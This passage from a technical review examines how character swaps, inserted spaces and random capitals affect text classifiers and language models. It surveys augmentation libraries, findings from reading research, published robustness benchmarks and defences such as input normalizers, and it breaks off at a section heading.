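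Their data give this explanation little support. On normally written text, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 6.8% on the ARC questions and gpt-oss-20B scored 0.9%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the scoring program probably missed most of their answers. Scores this close to zero can hardly fall further.

The attention results have a similar problem. Qwen3-4B-Thinking initially gave the target very little attention, with a share of 0.006 on ARC, which alternating case raised to 0.010. In Qwen2.5-7B the share rose from 0.061 to 0.104. Both are increases of roughly two-thirds. The researchers also measured attention before the model produced its first token, so it had not yet written any reasoning that could have filtered anything out.

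## Swapping characters

The basic rule picks a word and a position in the same way as the rule for inserting a space. In a word of n letters, it draws a whole number i from 1 to n − 1, then swaps letters i and i + 1.

For "awful", the possible results are "waful", "afwul", "awufl" and "awflu". Many testers leave the first and last letters in place, so i runs from 2 to n − 2 instead. This leaves only "afwul" and "awufl", and a word must have at least four letters for a swap to be possible.

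Keeping each word's first and last letters in place rules out most possible swaps. The film review has 28 pairs of neighbouring letters within its words, but only nine consist of two inner letters. All nine are in "acting", "awful", "plot", "made" and "sense", so the other five words never change.

### Variants

| Variant | Example |
|---|---|
| Any neighbouring letters in a word | The acting was awflu and the plot made no sense. |
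| Neighbouring inner letters | The acting was awufl and the plot made no sense. |
| Any two inner letters | The acting was aufwl and the plot made no sense. |
| Any neighbouring characters in the text | The acting wa sawful and the plot made no sense. |
| Inner letters of every word scrambled | The atcnig was aufwl and the polt mdae no snese. |

niacin treats the whole text as one string, so it can swap a letter with a space. The review has 47 pairs of neighbouring characters, and 18 of them include a space. Nearly four in ten swaps therefore move a word boundary, which makes it hard to tell whether a classifier failed because of letter order or because of spacing. A tester who wants to study letter order should apply the rule to each word separately.

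nlpaug, another Python library for altering text, has a "middle" mode. Its documentation says that this mode swaps neighbouring letters and avoids the first and last. In the code, however, the second letter of the pair can come from any inner position, which is how "awful" can become "aufwl".

When the library swaps the first two letters of a capitalized word, it keeps the capital at the front, so "Terrible" becomes "Etrrible". A simpler program would produce "eTrrible", which would also test the effect of changing letter case.

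augmenty goes through a word from left to right, swaps at each gap with probability p, and stops after one swap. The chance that the swap falls at gap k is

p(1 − p)^(k − 1).

At p = 0.1, this probability is 10% for the first gap and 7% for the fourth. At p = 0.5, it is 50% and 6%, so high values of p mostly damage the start of the word.

Defaults can differ even within one library. TextFlint's general typo function protects both outer letters, but its version for names protects only the first.

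### Swaps that change nothing and letters that travel

Swapping two identical letters leaves a word unchanged. In "terrible", this happens in one of the five inner swaps. "Good" and "poor" each have only one inner swap, which exchanges two o's, so swapping only inner letters can never alter either word. Both words are common in reviews, and the test will make a classifier that relies on them look more robust than it is.

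If the first and last letters of a word stay fixed, a program that keeps drawing new positions in the same word until the text changes will run forever on "good", because the two inner letters are the same. It is better to choose only from pairs of different letters and skip words that have none.

The other trap is that processing a word from left to right, as Heigold and colleagues did, can move the same letter more than once. Their rule swaps adjacent letters at each position in turn, with a fixed probability. If it swaps the first two letters of "awful", the word becomes "waful". A swap at the next position moves the "a" again and gives "wfaul". Two more swaps move it to the end, giving "wfula".

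At a 10% swap rate, a letter that has just moved forward has a one in ten chance of being swapped again, unless it has reached the end of the word. At 50%, this happens half the time, and the text no longer looks like simple typing slips. niacin avoids this by skipping past both letters after each swap, so no letter moves more than one place. With the probability set to 1, it turns "awful" into "waufl".

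nlpaug can pick several letters in a long word and swap them one after another, so a later swap may undo an earlier one. For example, it might swap the third letter with the fourth and then the fourth with the third. Comparing the finished word with the original catches this.

### What a swap tests

A swap within a word keeps every letter and changes only the order. If sort means "put the letters in alphabetical order", an edited word w* always satisfies

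sort(w*) = sort(w).

Swapping characters changes their order but keeps every letter, so if a classifier changes its answer when "awful" becomes "awufl", a missing letter can't be the cause. Heigold and colleagues point out that replacing letters instead keeps the order but loses information to random characters.

A swap also resembles the common typing error of hitting two keys in the wrong order. "Teh" is probably the best-known example in English, but a rule that keeps the first and last letters in place can't produce it.

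### How people read swapped letters

People recognise a word with two swapped letters much more easily than a word with two replaced letters. Psychologists call this the transposed letter effect.

*A backwards glance at words* describes the usual experiment. A row of symbols appears on a screen, followed by a string of lowercase letters for about 50 milliseconds and then a string of capitals. The participant decides whether the capitals spell a real word. Seeing "jugde" first speeds up the response to "JUDGE" more than seeing "jupte" does. The effect also appears when the swapped letters have another letter between them, as in "caniso" for "CASINO".

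Swapped letters can also mislead people. According to *Exploring the Character Transposition Effect and Locus in Chinese Word Recognition*, participants asked to reject non-words are slower and less accurate with "cholocate" than with "choronate", presumably because "cholocate" looks more like "chocolate".

Results for whole sentences are similar. *Reading without spaces* summarises an eye-tracking study by Rayner, White, Johnson and Liversedge, in which participants read sentences such as "The boy cuold not slove the probelm so he aksed for help". They read fairly fluently, but they looked at words for longer and went back to earlier text more often than with normal spelling.

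#### Limits of the effect

The position of a swap matters most for test design. *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading* reviews work by White and colleagues, who found that swaps at the start or end of a word ("rpoblem", "problme") disrupted reading more than swaps inside it ("porblem", "probelm"). Swaps at the start were the most disruptive.

*Flexible letter-position coding in Chinese-English L2 bilinguals* reports research in which readers looked longer at a word when the swapped letters were further apart, or when one was a vowel and the other a consonant. Words were easier to identify in a meaningful sentence.

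A swap can also do more harm when it crosses the boundary between two parts of a word. *Morphological Processing as We Know It* describes research in which a brief glimpse of "sunhsine" helped people name "sunshine" as much as the correct spelling did. "Susnhine", where the swap crosses the boundary between "sun" and "shine", helped no more than a string with replaced letters.

The effect also varies between writing systems. *Masked transposition priming effects are observed in Korean in the same–different task* found a small effect in Korean when people judged whether two strings were the same, which differed from the researchers' earlier results with word recognition.

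These findings explain why testers often keep the first and last letters in place, because the edited text then stays easy to read and its correct label probably stays the same. They also contradict the popular claim that the order of the inner letters hardly matters. That claim spread through an internet passage of scrambled words wrongly attributed to a Cambridge University study.

Testers skip short words partly because two- and three-letter words have no inner pair to swap. Short words also turn easily into other words, as when "no" becomes "on". But skipping them excludes much of ordinary text. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* reports that about 44% of words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, have fewer than four characters. Editing 10% of the remaining words would change less than 6% of all words, so a paper should say which words its rate refers to.

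### Swaps that spell another word

An inner swap in "from" always produces another real word, "form". "Trial" has two possible inner swaps, and one gives "trail". *Orthographic codes in visual word recognition* mentions the related pair "trailed" and "trialed".

The rest of the sentence usually makes the intended word clear. Anyone who reads "please cancel my free trail" knows what the customer wants, and a classifier that sorts customer requests should still recognise a cancellation.

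Swaps of outer letters can be harder to undo. "The plot is unclear" is a complaint, but swapping the first two letters of "unclear" gives "The plot is nuclear", which could describe a thriller about a bomb.

When a swap turns one real word into another, such as "trial" into "trail", a word-level model processes the result as an ordinary word, whereas it treats other misspellings as unknown words. A spelling checker that only looks words up in a dictionary won't correct the swap. Testers can reject such edits with a dictionary check, but typists make these mistakes too, so it is probably more useful to keep them and report them separately.

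### Tagging and translation in 2017

Heigold and colleagues found the drop in tagging accuracy described earlier when they swapped letters at 10% of positions. At that rate, a six-letter word has a 41% chance of at least one swap.

The researchers tested German-to-English translation at half that rate. The table shows BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches the wording of a human translation, from 0 to 100. Both models were trained only on clean text.

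| German text | Subword model | Character model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 31.6 | 30.7 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped, 5% of positions | 19.8 | 25.0 |
| Characters replaced, 5% of positions | 16.1 | 21.7 |
| Inner letters of every word scrambled | 3.6 | 5.4 |

Swaps lowered the subword model's score by 37% and the character model's by 19%. They did less harm than replacements at the same rate, even though a swap moves two letters and a replacement changes only one. This fits the idea that losing a letter is worse than misplacing it. Scrambling was by far the most damaging, but it also altered far more words.

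Retraining also suggested that swaps and scrambles pose a similar problem. When Heigold and colleagues trained the tagger on text with swapped letters, its accuracy rose by about ten points on scrambled words but fell slightly on text with replaced characters.

These scores probably overstate the risk for a classifier, which doesn't have to deal with every word in the sentence as a translation system does.

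### Swapping the words that matter

*Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2020) applies character swaps to RACE, a collection of multiple-choice reading questions from English exams. Its benchmark, AdvRACE, contains four altered versions of the RACE test set, each with 4,934 questions. One version, CharSwap, swaps neighbouring inner letters in words of at least four letters.

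The researchers adapted the rule from Belinkov and Bisk but found that applying it to every word sometimes made the text hard even for people. They therefore applied it only to likely keywords, which were the content words in the question and any content words in the passage that also appeared in the question or the answer options. The rule altered 7.1% of all words.

| Reader | Original questions | CharSwap |
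|---|---|---|
| People (50 questions) | 100.0 | 94.0 |
| ALBERT | 86.0 | 73.0 |
| RoBERTa | 83.7 | 69.4 |
| XLNet | 79.9 | 63.4 |
| BERT | 68.5 | 48.8 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers. The six-point difference for people comes from three wrong answers, which Si and colleagues attribute to ordinary misunderstandings of the text. The models lost 13 to 20 points. Guessing among four options gives 25% on average, so BERT lost about 45% of its advantage over guessing.

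CharSwap targets keywords, so it isn't a purely random test, although it finds them without using any model's output. It also disrupts the shortcut of matching the wording of the answer options to the passage. In one example, a wrong option mentions "the area of the parking lot", while the edited passage has "aera" and "pakring", so a model that uses this shortcut loses those matches. A sentiment classifier doesn't depend on matching two texts, so the same swaps might hurt it less.

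Adding swapped texts to the training set helped only a little. RoBERTa's score on CharSwap rose from 69.4% to 74.1%, while its score on the original questions fell from 83.7% to 81.5%.

### One swap in a clinical text

*Deep learning models are not robust against noise in clinical text* (Moradi, Blagec and Samwald, 2021) found that a single edit can also matter, using three models trained on medical notes. Its rule swapped a random letter with a neighbour, at most once per text. Unlike CharSwap, the rule could move the first or last letter and did not search for keywords.

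| Task | ClinicalBERT | ClinicalXLNet | ClinicalELMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 82.4 → 76.4 | 85.1 → 79.2 | 78.5 → 73.8 |
| Finding descriptions of patients, treatments and outcomes | 73.6 → 66.7 | 77.7 → 70.7 | 69.4 → 63.8 |
| Identifying relations between problems and treatments | 73.2 → 69.6 | 74.1 → 68.5 | 69.5 → 65.2 |
| Rating how similar two sentences are | 83.7 → 76.3 | 85.9 → 78.3 | 77.4 → 70.4 |

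The task in the first row is the closest to ordinary text classification. The model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The scores are accuracies on 1,422 pairs, so ClinicalBERT's drop of six points means about 85 more wrong answers, which is a lot for one swap. The sentences are often short, which probably makes a random edit more likely to hit an important word.

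In one of the researchers' examples, the first sentence reports no "symtpoms" and the second mentions "seveer" abdominal pain. ClinicalBERT labelled the pair a contradiction when it was spelled correctly, but not after these two swaps.

The study provides no evidence that a single swap is milder than other single-letter edits. On the same task, ClinicalBERT scored 76.4% after a swap, 76.8% after a deletion or an insertion, and 77.1% after a replacement. These differences amount to ten pairs or fewer, too few to rank the edits.

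ClinicalELMo, which builds its word representations from characters, had the smallest drop in score in three of the four tasks. But it also had the lowest score on unaltered text in every task. After a swap, ClinicalXLNet was still more accurate than ClinicalELMo at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Moradi and colleagues also asked ten people with medical training whether edited texts kept their meaning. In a set of 30 texts, the majority said yes in 87% of cases. The set mixed all the character edits with several word edits, so there is no separate figure for swaps.

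### How much information the order carries

*Typoglycemia under the Hood* examines how a model can ignore the order of a word's inner letters and still work well. Some models ignore this order by design, such as the word recogniser in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings*, so they can't distinguish "form" from "from" by spelling alone.

To find out how often this happens, the researchers sorted the inner letters of each word alphabetically, which turns "awful" into "afuwl". All inner scrambles of a word have the same sorted form, so two different words collide when one is an inner scramble of the other, as with "there" and "three" or "except" and "expect". A harsher version sorts all the letters, which turns "awful" into "afluw" and makes "how" collide with "who".

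The researchers counted 1,094,782 distinct words in the British National Corpus. Sorting the inner letters made 1,372 of them collide, or about one in 800, while sorting all the letters made 13,904 collide, or about one in 80.

Collisions are more common in running text than these shares suggest, because some of the colliding words are very common. With inner sorting, each colliding word appears 1,828 times on average, or 2.5 million times in total across all colliding words. The corpus has roughly 100 million words, so about one word in 40 is ambiguous. With full sorting, more than one word in three is ambiguous.

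#### Resolving collisions from context

The researchers then tested whether the right word can be identified from the rest of the sentence. They hid a colliding word and compared BERT's scores for the candidates. BERT scored the original word highest in 96.6% of about 2.6 million sentences for inner sorting, and in 97.0% of about 36 million for full sorting.

BERT wasn't simply choosing the more common word. When the hidden word was "cloud", it chose "cloud" over the much more common "could" 99.9% of the time. But it did badly on some rarer pairs, and chose "spectre" over "sceptre" in only 39% of the sentences where "spectre" was correct. The scoring method may be partly responsible, because for words of several tokens it averages the tokens' scores at a single position.

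This experiment shows that context can usually resolve the ambiguity when the rest of the sentence is spelled correctly, as it was in every example. It doesn't test how well BERT reads scrambled text.

#### Training on sorted text

In a final experiment, the researchers trained three small BERT models from scratch on English Wikipedia, each with its own tokenizer. One used normal text, one used text with sorted inner letters, and one used fully sorted text. They evaluated the models on GLUE, a collection of language tasks that includes SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative.

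| Training text | Training steps | GLUE average | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 500,000 | 71.2 | 84.7 |
| Inner letters sorted | 500,000 | 67.5 | 78.5 |
| Inner letters sorted | 2,000,000 | 70.9 | 84.2 |
| All letters sorted | 500,000 | 69.4 | 85.8 |
| All letters sorted | 2,000,000 | 69.4 | 84.4 |

With four times as much training, the model with sorted inner letters almost caught up with the normal model. The normal model didn't get the extra training, so the gap under equal training is probably larger. Extra training didn't raise the fully sorted model's average score, and the researchers conclude from this that full sorting loses information that inner sorting keeps. The evidence is fairly weak, because each result comes from a single training run and the fully sorted model did better at first.

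The sentiment scores still suggest that a classifier can do without most information about letter order. A normal model that fails on "awufl" therefore has enough information to identify the word but hasn't learned to use it. The sorted models had an easier task, since "awful" always appeared to them as "afuwl", whereas random swaps misspell it in several ways.

The study didn't test large language models, but it cites 2025 work by Wang and colleagues, which found that their ability to recover a scrambled word depends more on the word's form than on its context. This is compatible with the BERT results. Most scrambled words match only one real word, so a model can identify them from their letters and needs context mainly for pairs such as "form" and "from".

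## Which models are sensitive, and to which edits

Researchers have mostly tested inserted spaces, random capitals and swapped letters on different models and tasks, so their results don't show which edit does the most harm or which model is most robust. That requires studies that test several edits on the same models. Such studies exist, but most report averages over many kinds of edit.

### Four classifiers from 2021

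Dhole and colleagues tested NL-Augmenter's rules on four popular classifiers from Hugging Face. Two were RoBERTa-base models that label film reviews as positive or negative, one trained on single sentences (SST-2) and the other on whole reviews (IMDB). An uncased BERT model predicted whether two questions have the same meaning, and a RoBERTa-large model predicted whether one sentence follows from another. The team perturbed a random fifth of each validation set, changing only the first text when the input was a pair.

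The table gives the average accuracy drop in percentage points for rules that change characters and rules that change vocabulary:

| Classifier | Character rules | Character rules tested | Vocabulary rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, short reviews | 16.5 | 2 | 5.8 |
| BERT-base, question pairs | 12.5 | 2 | 5.0 |
| RoBERTa-large, sentence pairs | 31.0 | 1 | 4.4 |
| RoBERTa-base, long reviews | 26.0 | 2 | 2.4 |

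The character rules lowered accuracy more than the vocabulary rules partly because they changed more of the texts. The character rules changed 95% to 100% of the texts, while the vocabulary rules changed only 61% to 73%, often because a text contained no suitable word. If accuracy on the unchanged texts stayed the same, the vocabulary rules lowered accuracy by 3.3 to 8.7 points on the texts they changed, which is still well below the drops for the character rules.

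Each of these averages rests on one or two rules, which the paper doesn't name. Those rules may not include space insertion, uppercasing or character swaps, because the library also has character edits for keyboard typos, scanning errors and look-alike symbols. The averages therefore don't measure sensitivity to any of the three edits covered here.

These averages are also a poor basis for ranking the classifiers. Dhole and colleagues call RoBERTa-large the most brittle of the four, but its figure comes from a single rule. If the other three averages combine that rule with a milder one, they would be lower even if all four classifiers were equally brittle.

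The two RoBERTa-base models are the easiest to compare because they do the same task on texts of different lengths. The vocabulary rules did less harm to the long reviews than to the single sentences, as expected, since a long review usually repeats its verdict and should better survive a few damaged words. But the character rules did more harm to the long reviews. Fragmentation may be part of the reason, because it can push the end of a long review past the model's length limit. With so few rules, the difference could also depend on which ones the testers happened to run.

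Dhole and colleagues describe their own analysis as shallow and say that each rule needs separate study.

### Edits that are easy to detect

Zhang and colleagues asked why a model copes with some edits and not with others. Their hypothesis is that a model suffers most from the edits it could most easily learn to detect. They call this ease of detection learnability and measure it in four steps:

1. Discard the real labels and give every text a new label, 0 or 1, by the equivalent of a coin toss.
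2. Perturb each training text labelled 1 with probability p, and leave all texts labelled 0 alone.
3. Train the model to predict the new labels.
4. Take the test texts labelled 1 and measure the model's accuracy on them twice, first with all of them perturbed and then with all of them clean. Learnability is the first accuracy minus the second.

The coin toss ensures that the two groups differ systematically only in the edits. If the researchers had kept the real labels and perturbed only the positive reviews, the model could have told the groups apart by words such as "wonderful".

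If the trained model assigns label 1 to 80% of the perturbed texts and 30% of their clean versions, the learnability is 0.5. A model whose predictions the edit doesn't change scores 0, and a perfect detector scores 1.

The value p is the share of texts labelled 1 that are perturbed, however many characters the rule changes in each. At p = 0.01, the edit appears in only one of every hundred such texts. Zhang and colleagues used eight values of p from 0.001 to 1. At p = 1 every model learned to detect every edit, so the interesting differences are at low values, where the model has few perturbed examples to learn from.

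To get one number for each pair of model and edit, they plot learnability against p on a logarithmic scale and take the area under the curve. They call this area the average learnability, although it can exceed 1, with a maximum of 3 if the logarithm is to base 10.

The study used cased versions of BERT and XLNet, RoBERTa, and TextRNN, an older type of network without large-scale pretraining. These are the average learnability scores across the four models for five of the eight edits:

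| Edit | IMDB film reviews | Yelp reviews | Question pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces added or removed | 1.361 | 1.504 | 0.601 |
| Keyboard typos | 1.578 | 1.479 | 0.808 |
| Random capitals | 1.716 | 1.677 | 1.150 |
| Look-alike letters | 1.934 | 1.976 | 1.648 |
| Digits in place of letters | 2.065 | 2.053 | 1.738 |

Random capitals were easier to detect than whitespace changes or keyboard typos on all three datasets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that whitespace changes affect subword tokenization less, or that the pretrained models' training text already contained similar noise. The eight edits do not include letter swaps.

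On film reviews, much of the difference comes from TextRNN, which scored 0.878 for whitespace and 2.039 for capitals. Without it, the averages are close together, at 1.52 for whitespace, 1.58 for typos and 1.61 for capitals.

The comparison also doesn't separate the kind of edit from the number of edits. In the paper's example sentence, the capitals rule changes seven letters, the whitespace rule makes two changes and the typo rule makes one. Seven changes are easier to detect than two, so capitals might not rank first if every rule made the same number of edits.

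#### From detection to accuracy

The researchers then trained the same models on clean texts with their real labels and tested them on perturbed texts. They measured robustness on a scale where losses of accuracy are negative. The rank correlation between average learnability and robustness was −0.643 on IMDB, −0.821 on Yelp and −0.695 on question pairs, so the edits that a model could detect most easily usually reduced its accuracy the most.

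This makes sense because an edit that greatly changes a model's internal values gives the model a clear signal to detect and also disrupts its normal use of those values. The result is still partly surprising, because the models in the accuracy test had never trained on the edits.

The correlations are strong, but the reported significance levels overstate the evidence for them. Four models and eight edits give 32 points per dataset, or 28 on Yelp, where the researchers left out doubled punctuation because reviewers already use it ("awesome!!"). Points that share a model or an edit aren't independent, but a standard significance test assumes they are.

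Zhang and colleagues plot the accuracy drops without listing them, so the study doesn't report exactly how much random capitals reduce accuracy. The learnability scores can't be used to estimate the drop, because a correlation of −0.643 allows many exceptions and the pretrained models' scores for capitals, typos and whitespace on IMDB differ by less than 0.1.

The researchers also say that they haven't shown a causal link between learnability and robustness, although they present learnability itself as a causal measure. The coin toss justifies a causal claim about detection, because if the model tells the groups apart, the edit must be the reason. It doesn't show that easy detection causes the loss of accuracy in the other experiment.

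Measuring average learnability takes a lot of compute because it requires retraining the model for every value of p. A single value can work nearly as well. At p = 0.02, the correlation between learnability and robustness on IMDB was −0.636, almost the same as for the full average. At p = 0.05, however, it was only −0.158, so anyone using a single value needs to check that it works.

#### Where noise augmentation helps most

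The same study tested noise augmentation by adding perturbed copies of the training texts and retraining the models. Accuracy on perturbed text tended to improve more for edits with higher learnability, with correlations of 0.756 on IMDB, 0.846 on Yelp and 0.750 on question pairs.

Noise augmentation helped most with the edits that had done the most damage. The simplest explanation is that these edits left more room for improvement, since an edit that lowers accuracy by one point leaves only about one point to recover. Zhang and colleagues argue that learnability also matters, because it could be a cause of both the damage and the improvement. Their data fit that explanation but don't rule out the simpler one. A study could distinguish the two by comparing edits that do equal damage but differ in learnability.

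The researchers measured the improvement only on perturbed text and leave any effect on clean accuracy to future work.

### Model size

Classifiers built on larger language models might handle typos better. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* tested this with 18 models of 1 to 13 billion parameters. The program that adds the typos makes one for every ten words at its lowest noise level. About 28% of the typos are meant to be swaps of neighbouring letters, and the others replace, delete or insert a letter. The program swaps only characters that touch typists type with different hands, because typists often get these in the wrong order.

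The paper reports relative drops, averaged over all tasks and languages, for the versions of the models that follow instructions. The figures in brackets convert them to points:

| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (1, 4 and 12 billion) | 9.9% (2.4) | 5.7% (2.9) | 3.7% (2.3) |
| OLMo (1, 7 and 13 billion) | 9.5% (1.7) | 7.9% (2.5) | 4.3% (1.7) |
| Qwen (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) | 5.7% (1.7) | 8.2% (4.0) | 5.7% (2.9) |

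The researchers conclude that larger models are more robust, particularly in the Gemma and OLMo families, and this is true of the relative drop in score. But typos lowered the scores of the largest and smallest Gemma models by almost the same amount, 2.3 and 2.4 points. The largest model's relative drop was smaller because its clean score was about 61, compared with 24 for the smallest.

The relative and absolute comparisons are both valid. The large Gemma model keeps a bigger share of its ability than the small one and remains far more accurate on noisy text, but users can expect typos to cause about as many extra errors in either model. Qwen's medium model did worst even in relative terms, so the Qwen models don't follow the Gemma pattern.

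These averages also include translation and mathematics, where scores fall more than in classification. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma scored 55.8% with typos at a rate of 10%, 49.3% at 40% and 43.2% at 70%. Guessing would give about 33%, so raising the typo rate from 10% to 70% removed more than half of the model's advantage over guessing. Typos that ignored the keyboard layout gave similar scores of 56.3%, 48.8% and 40.7% at the same rates.

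Sensitivity to typos also varies by language. Averaged over all tasks, the Gemma models scored slightly higher on English with typos (57.5) than on clean English (56.4), while their score on Russian fell from 57.3 to 50.5. Testers working only in English should therefore expect smaller drops from Gemma than the table shows. Qwen lost 5.6% on English and less on French, German and Russian, which contradicts the study's claim that English is consistently the most robust language.

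### Instruction tuning and worked examples

Instruction tuning is extra training that teaches a language model to follow requests. In the multilingual study, it raised scores on clean text but did not protect models against typos, and the tuned models often lost at least as many points as the untuned ones. On mathematics, for example, the tuned Gemma models' scores fell from around 48 to 33 at a 40% typo rate.

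The researchers conclude that instruction tuning may make models more brittle. The tuned models lost more points, but that doesn't establish brittleness, because they started with higher scores and had more to lose. The safer conclusion is that a model's ability to follow instructions doesn't show how well it reads misspelled text.

Similarly, going from no worked examples in the prompt to three improved the Gemma and Qwen scores but left the gap between clean and noisy text about the same. This negative result is useful because adding examples is one of the easiest ways to improve a language model's performance as a classifier.

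### Clean accuracy as a guide

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, which compares 41 models, is the closest of the recent studies to ordinary text classification. The models had to sort requests to a voice assistant into 60 categories, such as setting an alarm or playing music. The robustness analysis focuses on the 28 models that got more than 30% of the clean requests right.

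The study made typos by substituting, inserting and deleting characters, but it didn't test swapped letters. Swapping neighbouring words lowered accuracy by only 2.2 points on average, and removing punctuation had almost no effect.

The reported drop from lowercasing was exactly 0.0 for all 28 models. The requests were probably already in lowercase, since it's unlikely that so many different models would all ignore capitals completely. If so, the edit changed nothing and the result provides no evidence about sensitivity to case.

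#### Four models under typos

The study's main finding about robustness is that accuracy on clean text doesn't predict it. The paper describes the drops in accuracy as percentage points, but they may be relative drops. The test has 500 requests, each worth 0.2 points, so every drop in points should be a multiple of 0.2. The four typo drops that the paper gives for individual models are not. If they are relative, the drop for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, for example, is 11.7% of its 71.8% accuracy on clean text, which is 8.4 points, or exactly 42 requests.

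The last two columns work out the accuracy under typos both ways:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Reported drop | With typos, if the drop is in points | With typos, if the drop is relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8 | 11.7 | 60.1 | 63.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.2 | 6.9 | 57.3 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4 | 1.3 | 61.1 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8 | 25.9 | 25.9 | 38.4 |

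On either reading, the first three models score within four points of each other on text with typos, although they were more than nine points apart on clean text. With 500 requests, each score has a margin of error of about four points, so the models' order under typos could easily be different in another sample.

The paper recommends Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for input that is likely to contain typos, because its score dropped the least. But users care about how many noisy requests a model gets right. On that measure, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct beats Qwen2-7B-Instruct by only one point if the reported drops are in percentage points, and trails it by almost two points if they are relative to each model's original score. Comparing drops is most useful when the models have similar scores on clean text.

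The DeepSeek model's large drop may be partly due to the test's 20-token output limit, because the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A smaller model of the same type scored zero on clean requests because its reasoning used up all 20 tokens. If typos made the 7-billion-parameter model reason for longer, some of its errors would be unfinished answers instead of misread requests.

These results show that a tester can't assume the most accurate model is also the most robust, but not that accuracy and robustness are unrelated. The paper doesn't report a correlation across the 28 models, and its conclusion rests mainly on the contrast between the two Qwen models, which was measured on one random set of typos.

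### Fewer bits per parameter

People who run language models on their own hardware often compress them by quantization, which stores each parameter in 8, 4 or even 2 bits instead of the usual 16. The rounding changes the parameters slightly, which might make a compressed model worse at handling misspelled text.

Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, tested four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using six quantization methods and 15 perturbations. The perturbations included swapping characters ("teh capital"), changing case ("oF France"), adding emoji or slang, dropping filler words, and translating a word into another language. None inserted a space inside a word. The models answered trivia questions, so this wasn't a classification test.

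At 4-bit precision, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was about as accurate on perturbed questions as the full model. Across all the models, average accuracy under perturbation rose with total bits, the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used for each.

For a fixed amount of memory, 4 bits per parameter gave the best accuracy. For example, Qwen3-8B at 16 bits and Qwen3-32B at 4 bits both take about 15 gigabytes, though the second has four times as many parameters. Ayadi and colleagues explain the advantage by comparing each compressed model's predictions with those of its original. At 4 bits the predictions barely change, so the larger model's extra ability outweighs the rounding errors, but at 2 bits they change too much for extra parameters to compensate.

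The paper's summary goes further and claims that quantization makes models more robust to natural perturbations, but the evidence for an improvement concerns only the models' confidence. The researchers measured how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and how well this uncertainty separates wrong answers from right ones. Several 4-bit versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama did better than the original on this measure, but they weren't consistently more accurate on perturbed questions.

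By the same measure, larger models' uncertainty was a worse guide to which answers were wrong under perturbation than smaller models' uncertainty. This was true at 4, 8 and 16 bits, even though the larger models got more answers right. It could matter as much as accuracy for a classifier that passes uncertain cases to a person. A larger model would make fewer mistakes on badly typed texts, but the system might catch a smaller share of them.

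Ayadi and colleagues average these trends over all 15 perturbations. A missing filler word or an added emoji probably affects a model much less than a misspelled name in a trivia question, so the average may understate the effect of swapped letters. They plot each perturbation separately for the 8-billion-parameter model, but they don't show whether the advantage of 4 bits holds for swaps or case changes across all the model sizes.

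## Making models less sensitive

Choosing a larger model or compressing a model changes sensitivity to character noise only as a side effect. Developers can reduce it directly by cleaning the text before the model reads it, training the model on noisy text, storing letter case separately from spelling, or building a model that reads characters or bytes. Cleaning is the easiest to add to an existing classifier, and reading bytes is the hardest because it requires replacing the model.

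### Cleaning the input

Lowercasing all text removes random capitals, but it also removes any information the original capitals carried. Powalski and Stanisławek (2020), in *UniCase*, measured the effect with a cased RoBERTa model on eight language-understanding tasks from GLUE. The model's average score was 82.87 on the original texts and 82.31 when they lowercased all the training and test texts. This drop is small compared with the losses in finding names described earlier.

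A narrower rule would lowercase only words that contain both lowercase letters and a capital after the first letter. It would change "awFul" to "awful" and leave "Ohio" and "NATO" alone. It would also change "McDonald" to "mcdonald" and miss "Awful", though that is a much milder edit.

Split words are harder to repair. Bitton and colleagues built the Adversarial Text Normalizer to protect hate-speech classifiers. It uses only string rules, so it needs no training, and it processes about 77 texts a second on an ordinary server processor. It strips punctuation from inside words, removes extra whitespace, joins runs of single characters and replaces look-alike symbols with ordinary letters.

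In their examples, the normalizer repairs "a ugmented" but leaves "augment ed" as it is. The scores below are averages over five hate-speech classifiers on one test set:

| Edit | Before normalizing | After normalizing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| Invisible characters inserted | 46.5 | 74.3 |
| Spaces inserted between characters | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| Words split in two | 57.2 | 57.5 |
| Typos | 59.6 | 59.6 |

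The normalizer undid the invisible characters entirely and did no harm to clean text. It recovered only about an eighth of the loss from inserted spaces and almost none of the loss from split words or typos. On a second test set, HateCheck, it recovered more than half of the loss from inserted spaces, raising the average score from 17.4 to 33.2, compared with 46.5 on clean text. The edits were heavy, affecting at least 30% of words in some settings, so one or two stray spaces would lower the classifiers' scores less, even without the normalizer.

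Removing an inserted space, as in "aw ful", takes a dictionary. A program could join two neighbouring strings when the result is a word and at least one of the halves isn't, but it would miss "nowhere" split into "now here", where both halves are words. Bitton and colleagues left out anything that requires knowledge of words because it would slow the system down too much.

### A word recognizer in front of the classifier

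In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton proposed a small neural network that guesses the intended word for each misspelling before the classifier reads the text.

The recognizer represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between. "Awful" becomes "a", "l" and one each of "f", "u" and "w". "Awufl" has the same representation, so swapping inner letters doesn't change the network's input. To correct other typos, the network reads the whole sentence in both directions and predicts the correct word at each position. Pruthi and colleagues trained it on film reviews to which they had added misspellings.

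Its vocabulary holds 10,000 words, so it also needs a policy for words it can't identify. They tried three:

- pass the word on to the classifier unchanged
- ask a second recognizer with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, trained on a larger set of reviews
- replace the word with a neutral one, "a"

#### The attack

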